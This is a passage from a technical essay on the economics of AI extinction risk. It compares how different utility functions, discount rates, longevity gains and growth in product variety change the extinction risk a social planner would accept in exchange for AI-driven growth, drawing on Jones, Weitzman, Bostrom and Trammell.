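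The finite results support this defence, because verdicts that a reader might find absurd remain even when the totals are finite. The planner accepts a 96% risk when growth is just below the threshold, and in the shared example accepts the same risk for a boom that lasts only 50 years. The planner also accepts certain extinction after 20 years.

But the defence doesn't justify indifference between a 1% risk and a 99% risk from the same AI. A planner with γ = 0.7 would still prefer the smaller risk. The indifference comes from ranking futures by their totals alone. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) notes that discounting guarantees a finite total only if utility at each date is bounded. Economists who want to keep unbounded utility therefore need another way to rank two futures with infinite totals.

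The defence also assumes that γ stays at 0.7 at every level of consumption. Economists can estimate γ only at the incomes people have. Two people could make all the same choices at those incomes and still disagree about whether a billionfold rise in consumption would keep adding to wellbeing in the same way. One would then calculate an infinite total with AI and accept any risk, while the other might calculate a finite one and refuse.

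## What if explosive growth is only a possibility?

Forecasters disagree about whether AI would speed up growth much at all, so the planner can't assume growth of 30% a year. If γ is low enough to make the total with AI infinite, giving that growth a low probability doesn't make the expected total finite.

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of raising growth to 30% for ever and a 99% chance of changing nothing, so that growth stays at 2%. Either way, it carries the same one-off risk of extinction. If p is the probability of fast growth, the expected total for a surviving humanity is W0 + p(WA − W0), and the risk cutoff becomes

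δ* = p(WA − W0) / (W0 + p(WA − W0))

The shared example gives these cutoffs:

| Utility | Fast growth certain | 1% chance | One-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.7 | any risk | any risk | any risk |
| γ = 0.7, fast growth stops after 50 years | 96% | 20% | 0.0025% |
| γ = 1 (log utility) | 67% | 2% | 0.0002% |
| γ = 2 | 6.3% | 0.07% | 0.000007% |

With log utility, fast growth would add 700 to a welfare total of 350. A 1% chance of fast growth therefore has an expected gain of 7, which equals the expected loss from a 2% risk of extinction, since extinction would lose about 350. When the probability of fast growth, p, is small, the highest acceptable extinction risk shrinks in proportion to it. With γ = 0.7 and growth that never stops, the gain is infinite, so the highest acceptable risk is the same for any p above zero.

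Jones expects the danger and the growth to occur together. If the AI could kill everyone only when it also transforms the economy, the other 99% of cases would not affect the planner's decision. Under log utility, the planner would then accept the original 67% risk within the remaining 1%, making the overall probability of extinction about 0.7%.

### How sure the planner would have to be

For a planner with γ = 0.7, the expected welfare total is infinite unless the probability of permanent growth above the 6.7% threshold is exactly zero. This is true even if the planner shares Moll and Imas's doubts about fast growth, or expects physical limits to stop such growth but gives a one-in-a-billion chance that they never will.

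The expected total can also be infinite when the boom is certain to end. Suppose growth is 30% and has a 5% chance each year of returning to 2%, so the boom lasts 20 years on average. Each extra year of boom raises the utility from consumption by 7% after discounting, while the chance that the boom survives another year falls by only 5%. Every possible boom gives a finite total, but the expected total is infinite. It is finite only if the boom lasts less than about 14 years on average.

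The same reasoning applies to refusing AI today. If refusal leaves a small chance that a later generation builds AI and growth permanently passes the threshold, the expected total from refusing is infinite too, and the planner cannot rank the two options.

### Growth that might turn out worse than expected

Uncertainty runs in both directions. Suppose the permanent growth rate follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s². After t years, consumption is e^(gt), and the standard formula for the average of such an exponential gives

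E[c^(1−γ)] = e^((1−γ)μt + (1−γ)²s²t²/2)

The second term in the exponent grows with the square of t, while discounting subtracts only ρt, so the second term eventually becomes larger whatever the discount rate. The square appears because the unknown growth rate is permanent, which widens the gap between the fastest-growing futures and the others every year. If growth instead varied randomly from year to year around a known average, the exponent would grow only in proportion to t, and a high enough discount rate would make the total finite.

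Log utility is the exception. Expected log consumption is μt, so the expected total is 300 + 2,500μ, whatever the spread of growth rates.

With γ below 1, the expected total is plus infinity. With γ above 1, it is minus infinity, even though utility has a ceiling, because the economy shrinks forever in some futures. Take γ = 2, where flow utility is 7 − 1/c. If consumption falls by 2% a year, 1/c rises by 2% a year, which offsets the discounting and makes the total minus infinity. If the growth rate has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of 1%, the chance of a permanent decline at least that fast is about 1 in 32,000. Expected flow utility stays positive for about 480 years before these futures make it negative. The planner would still prefer everyone to die today, because death counts as zero and the expected total is minus infinity.

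A floor on consumption removes this result. At γ = 2, life at one-seventh of today's consumption is worth the same as death. If consumption could never fall below that level, the expected total would be about 323, compared with 325 when growth is certain to be 2%. Lowering the floor to a millionth of today's consumption would change the total by less than 1.

If the utility function has no floor, a tiny change in curvature reverses the sign of the expected total, from plus infinity at γ = 0.99 to minus infinity at γ = 1.01. In both cases, the contributions that make the total infinite take about four million years to return to their present size. A utility function with both a ceiling and a floor avoids these problems, whatever the planner believes about growth.

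### When the spread is unknown too

Assuming a normal distribution with a known variance makes it easier for expected utility to be finite. Geweke's *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility* (2001) described the existence of expected utility under CRRA as "fragile" because it depends on details of the probability distribution and of people's prior information. Nordhaus explains the central example in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). Expected utility is finite for every γ if the logarithm of consumption is normal with a known mean and variance, but unbounded for every γ except 1 if people have to learn the mean and variance from data by Bayesian updating.

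When people have to learn the variance of growth from data, their predictions follow a *Student's t* distribution instead of a normal one. The two look similar in the middle, but the Student's t has *fat tails*, meaning that the probability of an extreme outcome falls only as a power of its size. Utility changes exponentially with growth, which is faster than the probabilities fall, so expected utility is infinite. More data thins the tails, but no finite amount of data removes the infinity. Discounting can't remove it either, because it now appears at a single future date, before the planner adds up any years.

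Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, point out that researchers often can't tell from the data which of the rival distributions is right. They propose a normal density multiplied by a polynomial, which makes extremes more frequent but keeps expected utility finite at any one date. If the uncertain growth rate is permanent, the sum over all dates still diverges, for the same reason as with the normal distribution.

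### The dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) bases an argument about policy on this mathematics. Its model has two periods, the present and a future roughly two centuries away. Consumption is 1 today and C later, and log C equals a known mean plus a random shock multiplied by an unknown scale, s. People learn about s from n past observations, starting with a prior probability density proportional to s^(−k).

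Weitzman assumes γ above 1 and adds a floor, D. Below that level of consumption people die, and their utility is zero. The floor depends on λ, the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of catastrophe:

D = (1 + (γ−1)λ)^(−1/(γ−1))

With γ = 2 and λ = 6, this gives the same one-seventh as the shared example. Weitzman suggests a λ of about 100 for an individual human life and a much larger one for civilisation. At λ = 1,000, the floor is about a thousandth of today's consumption.

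The *dismal theorem* concerns how much present consumption it is worth giving up for one extra unit of consumption guaranteed in the future. For any given n and k, this amount tends to infinity as λ does. The theorem is therefore about marginal utility in the limit, and the amount is finite at any finite λ. Weitzman argues that the result doesn't require CRRA utility, only relative risk aversion (γ, in the CRRA case) that stays above zero as consumption approaches zero.

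The obvious response is to add a bound, as Weitzman had already done. The objection is that this replaces the infinity with a very large number that depends on a bound nobody knows how to set. This happens in the shared example if γ stays at 2 but permanent growth rates follow a fat-tailed distribution instead of a normal one. With a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, centred on 2% with a scale of 1%, the expected total is about 319 if the floor is one-seventh of today's consumption and several thousand below zero if it is one-millionth. Under the normal distribution, the same change in the floor hardly mattered.

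### Replies to Weitzman

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which don't cover a wide range of uncertain situations. The 2010 paper gives a simpler version in which fat tails alone are not enough to make expected marginal utility infinite. If the probability density falls like c^a as consumption c approaches zero, expected marginal utility is finite whenever a + 1 exceeds γ. From declines in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, Nordhaus estimates that a is about 4.2 for disasters in general and 2.4 for the very worst. If a is 3, the theorem applies only when γ is at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

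This is useful evidence about wars and depressions, but it comes from single countries that could trade with the rest of the world and receive its help. It also describes only the lower tail. The world economy has never grown at 30% a year, so no comparable record exists for the upper tail, which matters to a planner with γ below 1.

Nordhaus's other objection applies no matter how thin the tails are. With γ above 1 and no floor, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a strike were 10^(−1,000,000). Real societies accept small risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive, so Nordhaus suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

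Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviews these and other criticisms and finds only those about the utility function convincing. Several economists had objected that an infinite price for the first guaranteed unit doesn't mean society should give up everything, since the price falls as soon as society transfers a little. Millner accepts the mathematics but doubts that anyone can guarantee consumption to the future. If policies only change the odds, expected welfare can be minus infinity under all of them. With γ of 1 or more and no floor, any positive probability of zero consumption is enough to cause this, even without fat tails.

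Millner prefers a smoother utility function, proportional to −(ν + c/γ)^(1−γ) with γ above 1, which has a ceiling and stays finite at zero consumption. In an example with very fat tails, Weitzman's price varies by a factor of about 10^8 as ν goes from 0.001 to 1, but hardly changes as ν rises further. Millner also cites a theorem by Chichilnisky that if utility is bounded, changing outcomes of sufficiently small probability does not alter a strict preference between two policies. How small the probability must be depends on the bound, so a one-in-a-million chance could still determine the choice if the ceiling on the planner's utility is enormous.

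Bounding each person's utility may not bound society's total. Millner constructs a population whose members all have bounded utility but differ in their aversion to risk, which has no upper limit. The sum of their utilities can be minus infinity at a positive level of consumption because of a vanishingly small minority.

Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, raise the more basic objection that gambles with infinite expected utility contradict the axioms that justify maximising expected utility. One of these axioms requires that if extinction is worse than an ordinary future, then extinction combined with a small enough chance of something wonderful is also worse than that future. A planner who accepts any risk of extinction short of certainty violates this axiom. Arrow and Priebsch therefore propose utility functions with both a floor and a ceiling. The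 alternative is to exclude gambles with infinite expected utility, but then the planner has to declare permanent explosive growth impossible to keep the theory consistent.

Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formulation. That fits what the critics showed, which is that the infinity depends on assumptions about utility at consumption levels nobody has experienced. Dependence on such assumptions was a large part of Weitzman's own complaint about ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

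### Should tiny probabilities decide?

The general objection comes from the St. Petersburg game, in which a player wins 1 ducat with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 4 with probability 1/8, and so on. The expected prize is infinite, but the mathematician Gabriel Cramer observed in 1728 that no reasonable person would pay 20 ducats to play. Menger showed in 1934 that every unbounded utility function has a version of this game with infinite expected utility, so replacing money with its logarithm solves the original game but not every version of it. The boom that ends at an unknown date is one of the versions it doesn't solve.

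Considering more possibilities makes the problem worse. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that gives some probability to every world a computer program could generate, with more weight on simpler ones. If the agent's utility is unbounded and computable from what it observes, it cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. De Blanc suggests that the simplest remedy is a bounded utility function.

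Some philosophers accept that tiny probabilities of enormous gains should dominate, a view they call *fanaticism*. They argue for it with a series of exchanges, the first of which replaces a guaranteed benefit with a 99.9% chance of one a million times as large. Most people would accept that exchange. After 20,000 such exchanges, the chance of getting anything is about two in a billion, yet each exchange looked like an improvement. Anyone who prefers the original benefit must reject one of the exchanges, and so hold that beyond some point no increase in the benefit, however large, makes up for a slightly lower chance of getting it. People who think utility has a ceiling can accept this, because near the ceiling there is no benefit a million times as large.

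Weitzman accepts a similar conclusion about disasters, arguing that possible catastrophes deserve more attention because their probabilities are vague. With γ = 2, that reasoning supports large sacrifices to avoid a catastrophe. But with γ = 0.7, letting extreme outcomes determine the choice leads the planner to accept near-certain extinction for a one-in-a-million chance of permanent 30% growth.

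## How does a ceiling on utility change the risk a planner accepts?

The most common way to avoid infinite totals is to choose γ above 1, which puts a ceiling on flow utility. Jones does this in most of *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024.

With γ = 2, flow utility in the shared example is 7 − 1/c. Today's consumption gives a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, a tenfold rise brings it to 6.9, and infinite consumption brings it to 7, which is ū. A singularity that made everyone infinitely rich tomorrow would be worth 7 a year, or 7/0.02 = 350 in total. Ordinary growth of 2% gives 325. The planner can compare these totals, and they differ only slightly.

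### How long to run the AI

In Jones's first model, the planner chooses how long to use the AI. Running it for T years multiplies consumption by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−hT), where h is the yearly risk of extinction. To keep things simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. The planner maximises

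e^(−hT) × u(e^(gT))/ρ

One more year of use raises consumption by a proportion g, but adds a chance h of losing everything. The two balance when

v(c) = g/h

The discount rate drops out because the extra growth and the extra danger affect all future years in the same proportion. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk per year, the planner runs it until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, up from 6 today:

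| Curvature γ | Consumption multiplied by | Years of use | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 55 | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

Under log utility, v(c) = 6 + log c, so consumption must rise 55-fold for v(c) to reach 10. Jones compares that increase to the gap between the United States and the least developed countries today. With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, so v(c) reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%.

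If the risk is 2% a year, g/h is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that in all three cases, so the planner never turns the AI on. But with γ = 0.7 and a 1% risk, the planner never wants to turn it off. Each year of use raises the utility from consumption by 3% and lowers the chance of survival by only 1%, so a longer run is always better, even though running the AI forever makes extinction certain.

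This model overstates the AI's benefit because it assumes consumption never grows without the AI. If consumption also grew by the ordinary 2% a year, with or without the AI, the planner with log utility would run the AI for 30 years and accept a 26% risk, and the planner with γ = 2 would never turn it on.

### The cutoff for infinite consumption

Jones's second model is the one-off gamble of the shared example, with ordinary growth included. The total without AI is

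W0 = ū/ρ − 1/((γ−1)(ρ + (γ−1)g0))

The first term is what people would get if they lived at the ceiling from today onwards. The second is the shortfall from living below it until growth brings them close. An immediate singularity removes the shortfall, so WA is just ū/ρ, and the risk cutoff is the shortfall as a share of ū/ρ. The value of a year of life fixes the ceiling, because ū = v + 1/(γ−1) when today's consumption is 1. Substituting that gives

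δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ−1)g0/ρ)

Here ρ includes mortality, which the AI does not yet change. With γ = 2, the cutoff is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%.

The first factor is the share of the utility ceiling that people are missing today. They have 6 out of a possible 7, so if consumption would otherwise stay constant, the planner would accept a one-in-seven risk of extinction to reach the ceiling at once. The second factor accounts for ordinary growth, which narrows the gap even without the singularity. Growth of 2% a year halves the gap every 35 years, and with a 2% discount rate this halves the singularity's value.

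The case without ordinary growth follows a more general rule. Ord's *Robust Longterm Comparisons* shows that a technology that multiplies wellbeing at every date by k is worth using whenever the chance of survival is above 1/k. This holds for any discount rate and any population path that the technology leaves unchanged, as long as the totals are finite. A singularity at γ = 2 multiplies wellbeing by 7/6, so the required chance of survival is 6/7. Ord finds it plausible that some technologies could make life ten times better, and a little disconcerting that this would justify a 90% risk of extinction. The planner with γ = 2 never faces that choice, because no amount of consumption can make today's average life even 1.2 times better.

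In general, the ceiling stands at 1 + 1/((γ−1)v) times present utility. The cutoffs for other values of γ follow from the same equations:

| Curvature γ | Ceiling relative to present utility | Cutoff at 10% growth | At 30% growth | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 17.7 | 35% | 63% | 93% |
| 1.1 | 2.7 | 26% | 42% | 57% |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 10% | 14% | 17% |
| 2 | 1.17 | 4.9% | 6.3% | 7.1% |
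| 3 | 1.08 | 1.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |

Every total behind this table is finite, including those in the top row, where the planner accepts a 93% risk. A ceiling on utility makes the totals finite, but the planner becomes cautious only if the ceiling is low. With γ = 1.01, consumption has to rise about 10^30-fold to bring utility halfway from its present level to the ceiling. With γ = 1.1 it has to rise about a thousandfold, and with γ = 2 it only has to double.

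A low ceiling also makes the speed of growth less important. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones remarks that growth of 10% a year "would be just as good as a singularity". That is roughly right at γ = 2. Growth of 10% closes nine-tenths of the gap to the ceiling within 23 years, and the total with AI is 342, compared with 350 for infinite consumption. At γ = 1.01 the remark is badly wrong, since the total is 538 with 10% growth and 5,300 with infinite consumption.

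### Is the ceiling just another way of choosing γ?

Someone could object that this repair leaves the method as it was and just replaces an inconvenient parameter value with a convenient one.

The evidence on γ gives the objection some support. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari infers γ from how the value of life rises with income. In CRRA utility, a 1% rise in consumption raises the dollar value of a year of life by γ + 1/v per cent. Lashkari cites studies that put this increase between 0.5% and 1%. With v = 6, that implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, which would mean utility has no ceiling. With γ = 2, someone who consumed twice as much as the average American would have to value a year of life more than four times as highly.

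A γ of 2 also implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. At a fiftieth of the average, Jones's figure for the least developed countries, flow utility would be −43. Under log utility, life is worse than death only below about a four-hundredth of the average.

But the objection assumes that γ is the same at every level of consumption. Suppose instead that utility follows 6 + log c until it reaches 7, when people are about 2.7 times as rich as today, and then stays at 7 however rich they become. This planner has log utility at today's incomes, but the cutoffs are 4.0% for 10% growth, 4.8% for 30% growth and 5.3% for a singularity, slightly below those for γ = 2. If utility levels off at 12 instead, twice its present level, the singularity cutoff is 42%. The height of the ceiling can therefore change whether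 the planner accepts a given risk, even if the estimate of γ at today's incomes stays the same.

Two planners with the same γ can have very different ceilings. Growiec and Prettner's cutoff at γ = 1.5 is only 0.28% because their subsistence level is far below today's consumption, which puts present utility within half a per cent of the ceiling. That makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million. Replacing 430 with Jones's 6 and keeping Growiec and Prettner's other figures would raise the cutoff to 16%.

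The objection is right that a planner must still choose numbers even if utility has a ceiling. With CRRA utility, the important number is the gap between the ceiling and present utility, which depends on both γ and v.

### What the other parameters do at γ = 2

With γ held at 2, changing the value of life or the discount rate moves the cutoff within a fairly narrow range:

| Parameter changed | Singularity cutoff |
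|---|---|
| Value of a year of life v = 3 | 12.5% |
| v = 12 | 3.8% |
| Discount rate ρ = 1% | 4.8% |
| ρ = 5% | 10.2% |
| No growth without AI | 14.3% |
| None (v = 6, ρ = 2%, g0 = 2%) | 7.1% |

The cutoff still more than triples as v falls from 12 to 3. But even if v is 3 and the discount rate is 5%, the planner rejects any risk above 18%.

The value of life, v, also rises with consumption. Someone with half the average consumption has a v of 2.5 and would accept a 14% risk in exchange for a singularity, while someone with twice the average has a v of 13 and would accept 3.6%. Jones concludes that poor countries may be more willing to gamble on AI than rich ones, though with γ = 2 that willingness comes partly from the low value the model assigns to poor people's lives.

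When utility has a ceiling, a more patient planner accepts less extinction risk, the opposite of the result under log utility. With γ = 2, halving the discount rate lowers the cutoff for 10% growth from 4.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary growth eventually brings utility close to the ceiling too, so a singularity brings only a temporary gain, while extinction is a permanent loss. As the discount rate approaches zero, so does the cutoff, and Jones concludes that a planner who hardly discounts the future shouldn't risk extinction even for infinite consumption.

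That conclusion depends on growth continuing without AI. If consumption would stay constant without AI, Ord's rule applies and the planner accepts a risk of up to 14.3% at any discount rate. If ordinary growth stopped once consumption had doubled, utility would stay half a unit below the ceiling forever, and the cutoff would approach 7.1% as the discount rate fell to zero.

### Longer lives

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises Jones as finding that explosive growth is worth the risk of extinction only if utility is close to logarithmic or people expect to live much longer. The condition on utility is too strong, since the planner with γ = 2 still accepts an extinction risk of up to 4.9% for growth alone. Longer lives, however, do change the results greatly.

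If the AI halves Jones's baseline death rate of 1% a year, life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years and the planner's net discount rate falls from 2% to 1.5%. At γ = 2 and 10% growth, the welfare total with AI rises from 342 to 458, and the highest extinction risk the planner accepts rises from 4.9% to 29%.

Nearly all of that comes from the lower death rate. If the AI halved mortality and left growth at 2%, the planner would still accept a 26% risk. Raising γ doesn't change the accepted risk much either, because at a very high γ the planner values all years of life equally and just counts them. Cutting the net discount rate from 2% to 1.5% makes the discounted number of years a third larger, so the planner would accept a 25% risk.

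Notes on a 2023 lecture by Jones from Markus' Academy, a Princeton lecture series, describe this as trading "lives vs lives" instead of lives against consumption. Someone who cares only about staying alive is indifferent between a 1% yearly chance of dying from disease and a 0.5% chance of dying from disease plus a 0.5% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. The planner takes the same view, so anyone who thinks extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths will reject the 29%.

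The problem is clearer with Jones's more patient planner, whose net discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% if the AI halves mortality:

| Curvature γ | Singularity, baseline | Baseline, mortality halved | Singularity, low discounting | Low discounting, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 95% | 91% | 99% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30% | 3.1% | 91% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 27% | 0.9% | 91% |

With γ = 2, discounting less lowers the cutoff if the AI brings only wealth and triples it if the AI also brings health. The 91% cutoff comes almost entirely from additional person-years rather than higher consumption. At the ceiling, every person-year is worth 7, but the discounted number of person-years is 2,000 with AI and about 180 without it. That discounted number grows without limit as the net rate approaches zero, however low the ceiling on each person's utility.

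The cutoff is again much lower without permanent population growth. If every generation is the same size and people discount their own later years at 1%, halving mortality raises the value of a lifetime at the ceiling from 350 to 467, which gives a cutoff of 25%. The weight on later generations does not affect this cutoff, because every generation gains in the same proportion. This fits an October 2025 talk in which Jones said the tolerable risk for halving mortality at γ = 3 is 25%, even if the social discount rate falls to zero.

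Larger gains in life expectancy can justify much larger risks without any population growth. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live for about another 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise their life expectancy at any risk of extinction below 97%. Even 20 extra years would justify a risk of 33%. Bostrom's general rule is to launch if the risk is below

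1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

where q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after, and m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates. The utility ceiling at γ = 2 limits the improvement in quality, q1/q0, to 7/6. It puts no limit on the improvement in mortality, m0/m1, which is 35 in Bostrom's main example.

Discounting does limit the value of a longer life. If people discount their own future at 3% a year, the 97% falls to 44%, and complete immunity from death would raise it only to 45%.

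Bostrom also allows the launch to wait while safety research lowers the risk. For most of the starting risks and rates of safety progress he considers, the best delay is at most a few years, because people keep dying in the meantime. Ord similarly warns against reading a cutoff as a recommendation. A person dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but not if a nearby shop sells one for a dollar.

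### More people

Jones lets AI change how long people live but not how many are born. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) says this seems arbitrary, since such a powerful technology could surely affect births too and might create digital minds whose wellbeing counts. Harsimony's extended model therefore lets AI change the population growth rate directly.

Suppose the shared example's net discount rate of 2% consists of 3% impatience minus 1% population growth. With γ = 2 and a singularity, the cutoff is 7.1% if AI leaves population growth at 1%, 54% if AI raises it to 2%, and 95% if AI raises it to 2.9%. At 3%, the total is infinite, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction. Above 3%, the formula gives a cutoff of more than 100%, which puzzles harsimony. The formula no longer applies there because it comes from a sum that doesn't converge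 at those growth rates.

To make the planner more cautious, harsimony applies diminishing returns to population as well as consumption. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2%, the planner accepts a 52% extinction risk when every person counts equally, 36% when value rises with the logarithm of population, and 8% when it follows a more sharply curved CRRA function.

These lower figures depend on which population size the planner assigns zero utility. The cutoff depends on the ratio of two totals, so adding a constant to utility changes it. In deriving the logarithmic version, harsimony assumes that such a shift changes nothing and sets the starting population to 1. Since the logarithm of 1 is zero, today's population would then have zero utility.

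Putting a ceiling on the value of population also has an ethical drawback, because in a large enough population a million extra lives add almost nothing, however good they are. A planner who instead adds up average wellbeing at each date avoids infinite totals from population growth, but gives no weight to longer lives unless they also make people better off in each year they live. For this planner, an AI that cured cancer and heart disease but left living standards unchanged would not be worth even the smallest risk.

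## How high is the ceiling, and does growth raise it?

Even with the same curvature, discounting and growth, the extinction risk a planner would accept can vary several thousandfold with the value placed on a year of life. With γ = 2, a discount rate of 3% and AI growth of 30%, Growiec and Prettner find that the planner would accept a risk of at most 0.00115%, or about 1 in 87,000. If a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption, as in Jones, the same calculation gives a maximum of 7.8%.

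### The value of life behind the low cutoffs

The two calculations differ in where they put zero utility. With consumption C in units of bare subsistence, Growiec and Prettner use

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1−γ), or log C when γ = 1

This is zero at C = 1 and has a ceiling of 1/(γ−1) when γ is above 1. How close people already are to that ceiling depends on C0, today's consumption in subsistence units. The figure of 47,000 given earlier for C0 comes from their cutoffs under log utility, where

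δ* = (gA − g0)/(ρ log C0 + gA)

Their cutoff of 45.4% at a discount rate of 3% and AI growth of 30%, with ordinary growth of 1.75%, makes log C0 equal to 10.76. Their γ = 2 results provide a check. There the cutoff is very nearly

(ρ/C0) × (1/(ρ + g0) − 1/(ρ + gA))

or 0.54/C0, and with C0 = 47,000 this reproduces their 0.00115%.

The value of a year of life then follows from γ. It is log C0 when γ = 1, 2(√C0 − 1) when γ = 1.5, and C0 − 1 when γ = 2. Keeping their growth and discount rates but setting the value of a year of life to 6 changes the results as follows:

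| Curvature γ | Value of a year of life they imply | Their cutoff | Cutoff if v = 6 | Their wait before certain extinction | Wait if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% | 42 years | 34 years |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% | 196 years | 63 years |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.00115% | 7.8% | 379 years | 85 years |

(Growiec and Prettner's text once gives the γ = 1.5 cutoff as 0.0028%, a misprint for the 0.28% in their table.)

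In the γ = 2 row, a year of life is worth $1.9 billion to someone who consumes $40,000 a year. Removing a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, which is worth $1,000 in Jones's example, would then be worth $7.5 million.

Raising γ from 1 to 2 in their tables therefore changes both the curvature of utility and the implied value of life. If the value of a year of life stayed at 11 years of consumption, the extra curvature alone would lower the cutoff from 45% to 4.6%. The remaining fall, from 4.6% to 0.00115%, comes from a more than 4,000-fold rise in the implied value of life.

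The waiting times differ much less than the cutoffs. When utility has a low ceiling, the planner accepts certain extinction once discounting reduces the weight of all later years to roughly δ*, which takes about log(1/δ*)/ρ years. Lowering the cutoff by a factor of thousands therefore lengthens the wait only from 85 years to 379.

At γ = 2, the implied value of life is so high that tiny risks can determine the planner's choice. With a discount rate of 1%, the planner rejects an AI that brings 40% growth forever and is perfectly safe except for the 0.003% chance that it turns lethal after 50 years. That chance is negligible at lower γ. If the yearly risk instead rises with consumption towards a limit, a planner with γ = 1.5, a 3% discount rate and 30% growth accepts the AI only if that limit is at most 0.0088% a year. If a year of life were worth 6, the planner would accept a limit of up to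 about 0.5%.

A starting value of 47,000 would make sense if consumption were measured in dollars per year, which would put bare subsistence at one dollar a year. Setting subsistence at a dollar a day instead would raise the cutoff from 0.28% to 5.4% at γ = 1.5, and from 0.00115% to 0.42% at γ = 2.

Growiec and Prettner's view that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths doesn't justify these values, which would make extinction about twice as bad as those deaths at γ = 1 and nearly 8,000 times as bad at γ = 2. Their view gives no reason for the ratio to depend on γ. Other evidence on the value of life points the opposite way. In *Population and Welfare*, Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2024) find that the value-of-life factor has averaged nearly 3 across countries since 1960. With v = 3, the cutoffs would be 26% at γ = 1.5 and 14% at γ = 2.

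### New kinds of goods

Growiec and Prettner, like Jones, assume that the ceiling is fixed. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that growth raises it. He imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would notice that each extra horse adds less wellbeing than the last, and they might correctly conclude that utility approaches a ceiling as the number of horses goes to infinity. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with unlimited horses and nothing else. If wellbeing depended only on a single quantity of consumption, the American would have to consume more than an infinite amount.

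Someone with a million horses might also enjoy being richer than everyone else. To leave status out of the comparison, Trammell multiplies the number of horses everyone has and compares people in the middle of each society.

Economists who recognize that official statistics miss the value of new products usually correct the inflation rate. One standard correction is based on how much extra income would compensate people for losing the new product. Trammell objects that for some products no amount of income would be enough, so no correction to measured consumption can capture their value.

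Trammell's alternative has two quantities, total consumption C and the range of products L. Each product has its own utility function with curvature η above 1. If all products cost the same, people spread their spending evenly and consume C/L of each, which gives

u(C, L) = L × (1 − (C/L)^(1−η))/(η−1)

The ceiling is L/(η−1), where L is the range of products. More consumption only brings people closer to the ceiling, but doubling the range of products doubles it. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't count towards L, because people could always have bought two loaves. Growth models since Romer's in 1990 have included new products, but they treat products as substitutes, so enough of the old ones can always replace the new. In Trammell's model, products are complements, so no quantity of horses makes up for a lack of medicine. Trammell concludes in the abstract of the paper behind the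 talk that growth models "arbitrarily understate the welfare benefits of growth". Marginal Revolution reproduces the abstract in a 2023 blog post, *Growth models and new goods*.

The argument matters here because a ceiling that rises quickly no longer guarantees a finite total. Suppose L grows at rate ℓ and consumption grows faster. Flow utility approaches a ceiling that itself grows at ℓ, so the discounted contribution of year t approaches

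e^((ℓ−ρ)t)/(η−1)

These contributions shrink only if ρ exceeds ℓ, however large η is. If variety grew faster than consumption, people would leave some of the new products unbought and utility would grow only at g. For η above 1, the convergence condition therefore becomes

ρ > the smaller of ℓ and g

In the shared example with η = 2, utility becomes 7L − L²/C, with L starting at 1. The cutoffs are:

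| Growth of variety without AI | Growth of variety with AI | Cutoff at 10% growth | At 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 4.9% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 1% | 5.8% | 6.7% |
| none | 0.5% | 29% | 30% |
| none | 1% | 53% | 53% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 53% | 53% |
| 1% | 1.9% | 91% | 91% |
| 1% | 2% or more | any risk | any risk |

If new products arrive at the same pace with or without AI, the planner stays almost as cautious as under a fixed ceiling. Even a slight acceleration in product variety affects that caution much more than tripling consumption growth does. A model that treats AI only as faster consumption growth therefore omits the main determinant of how much extinction risk the planner accepts.

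The rising ceiling also undermines Jones's expectation that people become more cautious as they get richer. With a rising ceiling, a year of life is worth 7C/L − 1 years of consumption, which stays at 6 if variety keeps up with consumption. Trammell adds in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that some new goods might raise the value of an extra dollar by a larger proportion than they raise the value of life. People would then pay less for safety as they got richer.

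### How fast could variety grow?

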